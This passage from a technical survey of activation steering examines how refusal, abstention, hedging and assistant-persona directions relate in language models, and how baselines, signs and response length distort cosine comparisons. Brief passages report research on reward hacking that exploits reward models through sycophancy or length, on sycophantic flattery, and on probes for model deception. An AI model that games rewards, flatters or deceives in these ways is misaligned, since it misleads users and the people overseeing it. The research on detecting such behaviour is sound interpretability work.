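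Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right description of a vector may depend on the activation it is added to. Suppose a vector contributes −4 along a hedging feature. If the feature has a weight of 6 in the activation, adding the vector lowers it to 2. If the feature is inactive, adding the vector may instead activate a feature that points the opposite way. The same vector would then reduce hedging in one answer and add some other quality in another. Mayne and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

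As a remedy, Mayne and colleagues proposed running the autoencoder on the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the two lists of weights. This gives the encoder the kind of input it was trained on and allows negative differences, but it combines the errors of two reconstructions. They used this subtraction to count negative features, and left it to later work to test whether a vector rebuilt from the differences would steer like the original.

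Later work has dealt with parts of the problem. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains an autoencoder on steering vectors themselves, without centring them or using a bias in the decoder, the part that rebuilds the vectors. This removes the mismatch between training data and input, but the autoencoder's weights are still non-negative.

Wieciech and colleagues call the resulting use of two features for one scale "sign splitting". Their autoencoder design avoids it by keeping both positive and negative weights that are far enough from zero. The design by Zhu and colleagues also avoids it. But if such an autoencoder was trained only on ordinary activations, a steering vector is still an unusual input, and signed weights do not correct for that.

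*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) works with differences between activations. Under its assumptions, the method recovers a separate steering vector for each concept, up to the order and scale of the vectors. Scaling factors in results of this kind can usually be negative. If that is true here, someone would still have to check whether adding or subtracting each vector increases the concept.

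### What a steering score reveals about the sign

A high steering score shows that the experimenter used the vector with a sign that worked, but not whether that sign came from the extraction method, was set afterwards using the labels, or was found in a search over layers and strengths. Anyone who computes a cosine with the stored vector needs to know where the sign came from.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) state how they set the sign for one of their comparison methods. They subtract the average reference activation from each target activation, take the main singular vector, and align its sign with the difference in means. This subtraction keeps the difference between target and reference activations in the data. They also give every method's vector the same length and range of strengths. On Gemma-2-9B, difference in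 means scored higher than this method on all four benchmarks, but the gaps were small: 84.8 against 79.9 for truthfulness, 77.2 against 75.8 for personality traits, and 78.9 against 78.4 for emotions, all out of 100, and 0.48 against 0.44 out of 2 on AxBench. Centring, vector length and answer letters may therefore explain much of the far larger gaps in Im and Li's results, although the models and tasks also differed.

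A vector with the correct sign can still consist mostly of something other than the target concept. Xenos and colleagues tested this with ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics. The direction from the average of all classes to the target's average then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up 72% of its squared length. Its steering score fell by 46%. Their method, which keeps only directions along which the target varies more than other concepts do, reduced the cosine to 0.071 and restored most of the score. For a second direction extracted from examples skewed just as strongly away from those topics, topic alone would contribute −0.72 to its cosine with the first.

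A vector's name can also be misleading. In Im and Li's free-text test, GPT-4 was told to give the highest "survival instinct" rating to answers that were comfortable with being shut down, and the highest "wealth seeking" rating to answers with no interest in wealth. Adding the difference-in-means vectors produced higher ratings than subtracting them, which suggests that the vectors pointed towards accepting shutdown and away from interest in wealth. An analyst who relied on the names would misread the sign of every cosine with these vectors.

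Even the sign of a coefficient fitted to labelled data may not predict the direction of the steering effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the autoencoder features with the largest fitted coefficients for each task, then steered a small distance in both directions along each one. The coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs, depending on the setting, and at 50% the coefficient's sign is no better than chance as a predictor. The paper's own attribution score, which is meant to predict the effect of an intervention, had the same sign as the measured effect in at least 379 of 380 pairs, even at much larger steering distances.

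## Measured angles between refusal, abstention and hedging

The cosine of −0.4 behind the "anti-hedging" reading is invented. The closest quantity that several researchers have measured is the angle between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for epistemic abstention (declining for lack of knowledge). Abstaining gives no answer ("I don't know"), while hedging gives a qualified one ("possibly 1912"), but both express uncertainty. If refusing were the opposite of sounding uncertain, one would expect the refusal direction to point away from abstention too. All but one of the published cosines are positive, and the exception is tiny.

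### Refusal compared with abstention

The highest figures come from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), in which Son, Kim and colleagues built sets of four prompts on the same topic with nearly identical wording. One set consists of requests for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress, and the management office in the user's building. The model should decline the first because there is nothing to know, decline the second for privacy, and answer the other two. The researchers kept 213 sets on which all six of their models behaved this way.

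The knowledge direction and the safety direction were computed at every layer by subtracting the last-token activations of each answerable prompt from those of its matching refused prompt, then averaging the differences. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.711 and 0.794 in three standard models. Further training on a common set of refusal examples lowered it slightly, to between 0.699 and 0.750. In two newer models, the cosine was 0.781 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.721 for Gemma-3-12B.

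*Two Refusals or One?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Aaliyan, reaches the opposite conclusion with the same extraction method. Aaliyan took the difference in means on contrastive prompt pairs at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine between the safety refusal and epistemic abstention directions averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. At the layers with the strongest safety direction, it was 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.039 in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B value is the only negative one, and it is no larger in magnitude than the cosines Zhong and Li found with a random direction.

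Itai and colleagues' result falls between the two, but much closer to Aaliyan's. They used 64 pairs for each kind of abstention and took activations from Qwen3-4B at the final token of the query. Their knowledge pairs replace a real name with an invented one, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes a question about a novel that doesn't exist. The cosine between the knowledge direction and the refusal direction was +0.190. A third direction, for ambiguous questions that the model should ask the user to clarify, had a cosine of +0.163 with knowledge and +0.092 with refusal.

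These three cosines compare directions from different layers, because the researchers took each direction from the layer where it had the largest steering effect. Comparing across layers may understate the similarity if the model represents the same thing differently from one layer to the next. When the researchers compared the knowledge and refusal directions at the same layer, the cosine was roughly zero or positive throughout the network.

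| Contrast | Model | Layer | Cosine of refusal with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched sets of four | Llama-3-8B | Layer with the highest cosine | +0.794 |
| Matched sets of four | Qwen2.5-7B | Layer with the highest cosine | +0.789 |
| Matched sets of four | Gemma-2-9B | Layer with the highest cosine | +0.711 |
| Contrastive prompt pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Average over all layers | +0.049 |
| Contrastive prompt pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer with the highest cosine | +0.183 |
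| Contrastive prompt pairs | Gemma-2-9B | Strongest layer for safety refusal | +0.123 |
| Contrastive prompt pairs | Qwen3-8B | Strongest layer for safety refusal | −0.039 |
| Pairs differing in one phrase | Qwen3-4B | 17 for refusal, 19 for abstention | +0.190 |

### How the baseline changes the answer

Gemma-2-9B appears in the table with both 0.711 and 0.123, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. Reporting the best layer can't explain all of it either, because the highest value Aaliyan found anywhere in Llama-3.1-8B is less than a quarter of the one for Llama-3-8B. The examples and their baselines are the more likely cause.

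By the shared-component formula, raising the cosine between two directions from 0.123 to 0.711 requires a shared component that makes up about two-thirds of each direction's squared length. In the matched sets, that component could represent a decision to refuse. Son and colleagues required every model to decline both refused prompts and answer both controls, so both of their directions contrast the models' actual refusals and answers. Itai and colleagues had another model check their pairs but did not require Qwen3-4B to abstain. Their knowledge direction may therefore average over questions where Qwen3-4B abstained and questions where it made up an answer, which would weaken any component that represents abstaining.

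The common part could also come from how the controls were written. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts are about an individual and both controls are about an institution. The instructions for generating controls recommend public institutions for both the knowledge and safety controls. If many sets follow this pattern, both directions contain a shift from institutions to individuals that is unrelated to refusal. Itai and colleagues' edits have less in common, because one replaces a real name with an invented one and the other replaces a harmful action with a harmless one.

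Son and colleagues considered whether shared wording could explain their result. They concluded that the templates were not responsible, because the two refused prompts were less similar to each other than the two controls were at every layer. But this check can't detect a difference that both edits share. Suppose both controls have the activation a, and the refused prompts have a + u + p and a + u + q, where u is the effect of asking about an individual. The controls are more similar to each other than the refused prompts are, so the check is passed even though the two directions have u in common.

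The permutation test doesn't settle the matter either. It randomly swaps the knowledge and safety labels within each set and recomputes the cosine. After the swap, each direction averages over both kinds of refusal, so the two should be almost identical. The test can therefore show whether the two kinds differ, but not whether they are more alike than chance would predict. A more useful check would take pairs of answerable questions, one about an individual and one about an institution, and measure how much of each refusal direction lies along the difference between the two.

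A high cosine also doesn't make the two kinds of refusal interchangeable. Son and colleagues trained a probe to tell unsafe prompts from their controls, and it separated the knowledge prompts from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show that transfer works better one way than the other.

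### Eleven refusal directions and their sources

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* shows the baseline's effect across 11 directions, measured in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, at the token just before the reply. Of the 55 cosines between them, 54 are positive. The highest is 0.917, between the directions for refusing hate speech and refusing to help with crimes. The only negative cosine is −0.062, between the direction for incomplete requests and the one built from XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them.

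Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset as their baseline, and sharing a baseline would push the cosines between them upwards. The other direction, XSTest, uses its own harmless prompts, and the only negative cosine involves it.

The source of the refused prompts seems to matter too. Four of the directions come from a dataset called CoCoNot and concern requests that are incomplete, impossible to settle, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. Averaging each safety direction's cosines with these four gives a clear order:

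| Source of the unsafe prompts | Source of the harmless prompts | Average cosine with the four CoCoNot directions |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| SorryBench (four directions) | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

Each of the four CoCoNot directions subtracts WildGuardMix prompts from CoCoNot prompts, so it includes any difference in style between the two datasets. The CoCoNot safety direction includes the same difference, which would help to explain why it ranks highest. The kinds of unsafe request also vary between datasets, so style may not be the whole explanation. Style doesn't outweigh subject matter, since the CoCoNot safety direction is closer to the SorryBench directions (0.811 to 0.885) than to the other CoCoNot directions (0.550 to 0.719). Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain these differences,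 because directions rebuilt from fresh samples of a category had average cosines above 0.95 with one another.

An appendix to the study shows that a "refusal" direction depends on which requests are contrasted. One direction contrasts harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. Another contrasts harmless requests that the model wrongly refused with harmless requests that it answered. Both directions separate refusing from answering, but their cosine was only about 0.10, even though having the same kind of baseline would by itself push it towards +1/2.

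The usual refusal direction therefore seems to depend heavily on the harmfulness of the request. If an analyst compares it with a hedging direction and gets −0.4, the result may mostly reflect how harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests are rarer and gave a less stable direction, so the 0.10 figure is imprecise. Even so, isolating refusal requires holding the harmfulness of the request fixed.

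### A negative projection that is true by construction

Son and colleagues' study also contains a negative projection that is easy to misread. After finding that the knowledge and safety directions were similar, they split each into a common part and a part specific to its type. Let k and s be the two directions, scaled to length 1, and let c be the unit vector halfway between them. The specific parts are

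$$k'=k-(k\cdot c)\,c,\qquad s'=s-(s\cdot c)\,c.$$

The sum k + s lies entirely along c, so removing the parts of k and s along c gives k′ + s′ = 0. In this two-vector case of centring, the specific parts k′ and s′ are exact opposites whatever the data.

The lengths of the parts follow from the cosine as well. If the cosine between k and s is ρ, then

$$k\cdot c=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}},\qquad \|k'\|=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

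The values for the common and specific parts are 0.95 and 0.32 when the cosine ρ is 0.794, and 0.92 and 0.39 when ρ is 0.699. Son and colleagues report the same ranges, so their figures follow from the cosines and are not separate evidence that most of each direction is shared.

They then took the knowledge-specific part at the final layer as a fixed axis and projected both directions from every layer onto it. Both projections stayed near zero through most of the network. In the last layers, the knowledge projection became positive and the safety projection negative. At the final layer, it could not have turned out otherwise, because

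$$s\cdot\frac{k'}{\|k'\|}=-\|k'\|.$$

The same negative and positive values would appear at the final layer for any two directions that are not identical, even two with a cosine of 0.99. Someone who saw only the chart could therefore wrongly conclude that refusing on safety grounds is the opposite of admitting ignorance.

The arithmetic does not determine what happens at earlier layers, so the late separation is a real observation. Son and colleagues also found it with other reference layers. The size of the separation is harder to interpret because they did not scale the directions to equal length before projecting them. If the directions grow longer with depth, the projections will move apart in late layers even if the angles stay the same.

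The words associated with each end are better evidence about the difference. The researchers passed the difference between the two directions through the model's output layer, which turns an activation into a score for each possible next token. The knowledge end raised the scores of words such as "based" and "presently", while the safety end raised those of "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". These are different reasons for declining, and both could apply at once. The common direction raised the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The lower score for "certainly" is some evidence that refusal is not the opposite of hedging, though it may fall only because helpful replies begin with that word.

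### An abstention direction that contains hedging

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) looks more closely at what an abstention direction contains. It studies the choice between abstaining and confabulating, or giving a fluent but wrong answer. The main model is Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. Kazei asked it 784 factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, declined to answer 147 and got 402 wrong.

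Kazei extracted the direction from activations at the last token of the prompt at layer 28, with the 402 wrong answers as the baseline, and set the sign so that positive values mean abstention. Most of the other studies contrast abstention with questions the model should be able to answer, but here the model lacked the answer in both groups. A linear probe on the activations distinguished the groups 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question. The activations therefore contain information about whether the model will abstain beyond what those features provide.

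Three of Kazei's findings have conflicting implications for the cosine an analyst would get between this direction and a hedging direction.

The extraction method alone could determine whether a direction's cosine with a hedging direction is positive or negative. The probe's direction and the difference in means came from the same activations, but the angle between them was 63 degrees, a cosine of about 0.45. Kazei attributes this to the difference in means picking up the topic of the question and how recent it is. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the cutoff, while the wrong answers were on questions of every age. The probe's direction mostly reflected the style and opening words of the coming reply. If the difference in means had a cosine of −0.4 with a hedging direction, the probe's cosine with that direction could be anything from almost −1 to +0.63.

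The vocabulary of an abstention direction like this one would probably give it a positive cosine with a hedging direction that registers tentative or deferential language. The ten tokens the probe's direction favours most are all versions of "as", because nearly every abstention opens with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that are more active on abstentions than on wrong answers. The most selective was for hedging, followed by features for official language, polite phrasing and the "as" opening. A feature for apologies was active on 97% of abstentions, although the model never wrote "sorry".

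This list of features is more trustworthy than the ones Mayne and colleagues criticised, because Kazei encoded the direction and also compared feature activity on real abstentions and real wrong answers. But the autoencoder came from the base model, before instruction tuning, and it accounted for only half of the variance in these activations.

The model's confidence in its own words could lower the cosine. Kazei measured confidence by the probability the model gave each token as it wrote, and found that abstentions were high-confidence text. If an analyst defined hedged answers as those with low token probabilities, abstentions would be on the confident side, which would favour a negative cosine. The effect might be small with this baseline because many of the wrong answers are confident too, and the five most confident averaged a probability of about 0.95 per token.

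The last two findings are compatible. "As of my knowledge cutoff" reads as a hedge, but it is also a set phrase, so once the model has begun it there is little doubt about the next word. An analyst who calls refusal "anti-hedging" has to specify whether hedging means tentative wording or low confidence in the next token, since the same replies can score high on one measure and low on the other.

Kazei compared six candidate directions for abstention, including one feature from the autoencoder and one vector optimised directly to produce the opening words. All the cosines between them were positive, but some were as low as 0.09, which is lower than the +0.190 that Itai and colleagues found between abstention and refusal. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two directions represent different behaviours. Kazei did not test whether the abstention direction coincides with the safety-refusal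 direction.

### A direction for uncertain wording

Hedging has a published direction of its own, called "verbal uncertainty". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to a claim after hearing the answer. By this definition, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth".

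They sampled several answers to each trivia question and had a larger model score the uncertainty of each answer. To get each direction, they subtracted the mean activation for the questions with the lowest average uncertainty from the mean for those with the highest. They took the activations at the last token of the question in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from three trivia datasets were very similar.

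This direction mixes hedging with abstaining, which complicates the seemingly natural comparison with refusal. Ji and colleagues' scale counts "I don't know" as extreme verbal uncertainty, so the uncertain group contains abstentions as well as hedged answers. The direction would probably have a positive cosine with an abstention direction, in part because the labels put abstentions at its positive end. Its cosine with safety refusal is harder to predict, because trivia questions are harmless and a flat refusal to help with a crime makes no claim whose probability a listener could judge.

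Ji and colleagues also measured semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If the model says "I don't know" every time, its verbal uncertainty is high, but its semantic uncertainty is low because every answer means the same thing. Consistent abstentions would therefore tend to fall at the certain end of a direction for semantic uncertainty and at the uncertain end of a direction for verbal uncertainty.

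The correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty was weaker on datasets where the models abstained more:

| Model | Dataset | Questions on which the model abstained | Correlation of verbal and semantic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 5.4% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 9.1% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 42.8% | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 1.9% | 0.46 |
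| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open | 6.1% | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 15.4% | 0.15 |

The datasets also differ in difficulty and subject, so abstentions may not explain the whole pattern. But the pattern is what one would expect if abstentions score high on one scale and low on the other.

### The nearest published figure

Zhong and Li come closest to measuring the angle between refusal and hedging. At the last token of the prompt, they found a cosine between refusal and a compliant persona of −0.180 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.279 in Qwen2.5-7B. They request both hedging and refusals in their negative instructions, and in one of the positive instructions they describe vagueness and hedging as failures of helpfulness.

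The paper's main text describes the persona and refusal directions as nearly orthogonal because it compares their cosines with −1, the value for exact opposites. The appendix compares the cosines with those of random directions and so describes the two as opposed. The angles are about 100 degrees in Llama and 106 degrees in Qwen. The overlap is small for directions described as opposed, since removing the refusal component from the persona direction would reduce its squared length by 3% in Llama and 8% in Qwen.

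The appendix also reports that the cosine is negative at essentially every layer, so the result does not depend on the choice of layer 20. Across the layers in its table, the values range from −0.059 to −0.308 in Llama and from −0.031 to −0.342 in Qwen. This consistency rules out a fluke at one layer, but the negative cosines could still be an effect of the labels, which would appear at every layer where the model represents refusing.

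Reversing the persona direction makes it point from directness towards evasiveness, and its cosines with refusal become +0.180 and +0.279. The published result closest to the running example therefore suggests, if anything, that refusal goes with hedging. But the evasive instructions include requests for refusals, which could produce the positive sign on their own. The refusal direction is also built from harmful and harmless prompts that come from separate datasets, AdvBench and Alpaca, and Itai and colleagues warn that a direction built this way can pick up other differences between the sources.

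### Whether refusal is "anti-hedging"

None of these seven studies was designed to measure safety refusal against hedging, so they don't directly support the "anti-hedging" reading. Their indirect evidence tends to count against it. Refusal mostly has a positive cosine with abstention, the abstention direction in Qwen3-1.7B includes hedging, and evasive instructions move activations slightly towards refusal. An analyst who found a cosine of −0.4 should therefore first check the baseline, the labels and the definition of hedging.

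A real opposition remains possible. Safety refusals are often blunt, and abstentions may be a poor guide to them. Testing this properly would take four groups of replies: plain refusals ("I won't help with that"), tentative refusals ("I don't think I should help with that"), plain answers and hedged answers. Writing RP, RH, AP and AH for their mean activations, the two directions are

$$r=\tfrac12(RP+RH)-\tfrac12(AP+AH),\qquad h=\tfrac12(RH+AH)-\tfrac12(RP+AP).$$

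Both directions use the same four group means, but the effects of this overlap cancel. If the means were perpendicular and equally long, two would increase r·h and the other two would decrease it by the same amount, so the cosine would be 0.

The replies in the four groups should have the same average length, and the hedged answers should not include "I don't know". People should label the replies by their wording, with token probabilities recorded separately. The requests should be equally harmful in all four groups, which probably requires borderline requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

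Choosing the token is harder. At the last token of the prompt, the model has the same activation for a given request whatever it goes on to write, so one request cannot supply examples for several groups. The researcher would need closely matched requests that usually lead to different kinds of reply, and small differences between the requests could affect the directions. If the researcher averages over the reply instead, the same request can appear in all four groups, but the activations will also reflect the words already written. Measuring both would be best, since a model might represent a refusal it is about to write differently from one it has already written.

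The layer and the method can both change the sign, so the researcher should choose the layer before looking at the cosines and compute the directions with both a probe and a difference in means. Shuffling labels among replies to similar requests would show how negative a cosine could be by chance. The result would also need to hold in several models, because the refusal–abstention cosines vary so much.

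Unlike a simple comparison of refusals with hedged answers, the four groups also let the researcher extract separate hedging directions from the refusals (RH − RP) and the answers (AH − AP). If the cosine between these two directions is low, the model represents hedging differently when it refuses than when it answers. There would then be no single hedging direction for refusal to oppose, and the cosine between r and h would average over two different directions.

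## Assistant mode, response length and other shared components as measured

Chat models have a default character, the helpful assistant that developers train them to play. An instruction to behave differently may also move the model away from that character. Two trait directions could therefore point in opposing directions because one trait suits the assistant and the other doesn't, even if the traits are otherwise unrelated. Lu and colleagues measured how closely a model resembles its default character along a direction they call the Assistant Axis, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

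### Finding the Assistant Axis

The researchers began with 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five instructions to play it, which gave 1,200 responses. A second model judged whether each response was fully in character, partly in character (the model still identified itself as an AI) or not in character. The researchers averaged the activations over all response tokens, separately for fully and partly in-character responses, so one role could produce two vectors. They then centred the vectors and ran PCA.

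The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' scores on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The researchers also projected each model's default responses onto the components, scaled so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the other nine they checked. The largest difference among the characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

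They also computed the axis without PCA, by subtracting the average of the fully in-character role vectors from the average default activation:

$$a=\bar{x}_{\text{default}}-\bar{x}_{\text{roles}}.$$

This contrast vector had a cosine above 0.60 with the first component at every layer, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. These values are high for a space of thousands of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 is still an angle of about 45 degrees. At that angle, if a third direction has a cosine of −0.4 with one version of the axis, its cosine with the other could be anywhere from −0.93 to +0.36.

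### Why the contrast vector is the safer choice

Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which in another model might not be resemblance to the assistant. They had this problem with Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of their main models. Its first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default responses were not at either end.

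The contrast vector's definition also fixes its sign, because the vector always points from the average role to the default assistant, whereas the first components can have either sign. Their assistant-like end was positive for roles, but negative in all three models when the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits.

| Model | Positive end, roles | Positive end, traits | Negative end, traits |
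|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Engineer, analyst | Edgy, whimsical | Methodical, calm |
| Qwen 3 32B | Evaluator, examiner | Mercurial, edgy | Calm, solemn |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Interpreter, tutor | Flippant, impulsive | Diplomatic, supportive |

An analyst who compared the two first components without orienting them would probably get a negative cosine in every model. Assistant-like roles and assistant-like traits would then appear to be opposed, and the agreement between models would make the mistake more convincing.

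Even with its sign fixed, the contrast vector includes everything that differs on average between default responses and role-play, such as tone, formatting and whether the model calls itself an AI. It also depends on the list of roles, since a list with more ghosts and fewer consultants would have a different average.

The negative end of the axis is a mixture of many characters, so a low projection is hard to interpret by itself. In a test of harmful requests that followed a role-play turn, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. Projections were moderately correlated with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). Activations near the assistant end rarely preceded harmful answers, but those far from it could belong to a harmless character or a dangerous one.

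### Traits that look opposed because one suits the assistant

For each trait, Lu and colleagues took the difference in means between responses that expressed it and responses that suppressed it. In Qwen, the traits nearest the assistant end of the contrast vector included "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible". The traits nearest the opposite end included "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic".

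Flexible and dramatic are not opposites in ordinary language, unlike transparent and enigmatic, but their directions can still have a negative cosine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flexible direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the Assistant Axis, the dramatic direction has a cosine of −0.6, and the parts of them that lie off the axis are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two traits is then 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36. This value reflects only how each trait relates to the assistant, so it does not show that a flexible character is undramatic.

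Large positive or negative cosines are likely between trait directions because the directions vary along few axes. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance among the 240 traits in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama. Zhong and Li found a similar overlap in smaller models, where the main axis of 88 traits had a cosine of about 0.52 with their version of the Assistant Axis at layer 20.

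The same effect may contribute to the cosines reported in *PERSONA* (2026), which are +0.751 between the directions for calm and dependable, +0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless. The paper attributes these values to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text, and describes calm as a functional opposite of careless. But calm and conscientious are both near the assistant end of the trait component in Gemma and Qwen, so resemblance to the assistant could also contribute to the negative cosine between calm and careless.

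The Assistant Axis probably doesn't explain the whole −0.714 cosine between the two traits, because it would have to make up about 71% of the squared length of both directions. The analyst can check by measuring each trait's cosine with the axis, multiplying the two values, and subtracting the product from the cosine between the traits. A remainder near zero would mean the axis accounts for the apparent opposition.

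### Refusal is nearly perpendicular to the axis

The same calculation makes assistant mode an unlikely explanation for the "anti-hedging" reading. Refusing harmful requests and qualifying uncertain claims are both typical of a trained assistant, but Zhong and Li measured cosines between refusal and the Assistant Axis of only −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B. The axis can therefore contribute at most 0.118 or 0.060, in absolute value, to the cosine between refusal and any other direction. Even if the hedging direction coincided with the axis, its cosine with refusal would be only −0.118 or −0.060, far from −0.4.

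Assistant mode also explains almost none of the negative cosine between refusal and the compliant persona, so the labels are still the more likely cause. The persona direction had cosines of +0.100 and +0.127 with the axis. Removing the axis from both directions would change their cosine from −0.180 to −0.170 in Llama and from −0.279 to −0.274 in Qwen.

The cosine between the refusal direction and the axis is small at other layers as well as layer 20. Across the layers that Zhong and Li list, it stayed between −0.138 and +0.031 in Llama and between −0.089 and +0.078 in Qwen, where it changed sign several times. They took the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt and the axis from responses, so a comparison at matching tokens might show more overlap. Larger models could also differ.

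### Length and judged sycophancy

Most measurements of response length are of models' written output, and they show that the sign of a length effect can vary within a single behaviour. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. The audit covered 8,830 responses to prompts designed to elicit agreement or flattery. The length analysis used a sample of 1,200 responses, which AI judges had scored for sycophancy from 1 to 5.

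Longer responses tended to receive higher sycophancy scores, but the overall rank correlation was only 0.178. It rose to 0.548 for prompts in which users claimed authority in support of a false statement, and to 0.510 for requests to help with unethical plans. When users demanded praise of their intellect or abilities, the correlation was −0.163, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive.

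The judges may have favoured longer responses, or longer responses may have contained more flattery. Keough points out that a judge biased only by length should produce a positive correlation everywhere, so the reversal is some evidence for the second explanation. Either way, Keough correlated text length with judges' scores and did not measure activations, so the audit cannot show how much of a sycophancy direction is length.

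Response length could make two sycophancy directions differ. If a researcher built one from the authority prompts and the other from the demands for praise, the positive examples would tend to be longer in the first set and slightly shorter in the second. This difference in length would lower the cosine between the two directions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which defines sycophancy as endorsing the user's action, also finds it associated with shorter responses, and contrasts this with other work that links sycophancy to verbosity.

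Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector on the activations of a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training. The detector learned to recognise responses that earned high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws. A detector trained on one kind of exploit, such as sycophancy or excessive length, helped suppress other kinds, so the exploits seem to share something inside the reward model. What they share need not be length, since a general signal for poor responses that score well would transfer in the same way.

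### Hedging words as a measure of length

The length result most relevant to the running example concerns hedging itself. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to competition mathematics problems. The count separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.807, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Regressing out output length lowered the score to 0.474. The count had predicted correctness because harder problems produced longer answers, which contain more of every kind of word.

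If an analyst sorts answers into "hedged" and "confident" by counting hedging words, the hedged group will contain the longer answers, and the resulting hedging direction will point partly towards length. Refusals are often short, so their length alone could make refusal look "anti-hedging". Counting hedges per hundred words would remove the most direct link to length, although hedged answers might still be longer for other reasons.

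Directions with other names can also pick up hedging. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that probes trained on a narrow set of deceptive and honest examples appear to rely on hedging, shorter responses and a change of register. The researchers tested whether the probes were detecting the model's uncertainty about its next token, and found that removing this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0038. The probes therefore seem to detect tentative wording rather than low confidence in the next token. Such a "deception" direction could have a positive cosine with hedging because of the wording, and with refusal because of the shorter responses.

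### Length inside the model

Models also represent the length of a reply before they finish it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens of output remained, then added or subtracted the probe's direction at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B as the model answered 1,319 school mathematics problems. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering, 283 with eight units added, and 155 with eight units subtracted.

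If the model already represents the length of its coming reply at the last token of the request, a refusal direction extracted there could include a length component too. A researcher could test this by measuring the remaining-length direction's cosines with the refusal and hedging directions in the same model and at the same layer. If the cosines were −0.2 and +0.2, length would contribute only −0.04 to the cosine between refusal and hedging. A length direction learned from mathematics answers might not capture the length of refusals, so the probe would be better trained on a mixture of replies.

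### Few directions with length controlled

Few studies of trait directions match examples for length or regress it out. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), one of the few, extracts directions for the Big Five personality traits from 200 sentence pairs per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. This should keep most of the length difference out of the directions, but matching alone doesn't show how much length would otherwise have contributed. Measuring that would require extracting the same direction from matched and unmatched pairs and comparing the two versions' cosines with other directions.

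The study also gets its directions for low traits by negating those for high ones, so "low conscientiousness" has a cosine of −1 with "high conscientiousness" no matter how well the sentences are matched.

*Rift* (2026) compares results before and after matching prompt length, but it measures how widely activations spread across dimensions, not a direction. The prompts telling Qwen2.5-1.5B to lie were longer than the honest prompts, so the researchers padded the honest ones with repeated "Note:" tokens. Padding reduced the ratio of lying to honest spread from 1.489 to 1.326, and the lying prompt still had the larger spread in all 20 pairs. The paper concludes that the gap reflects deception, not length. But padding removed a third of the excess over 1, and repeated filler may add less spread than the same number of meaningful words, so length may still account for some of the remaining gap.

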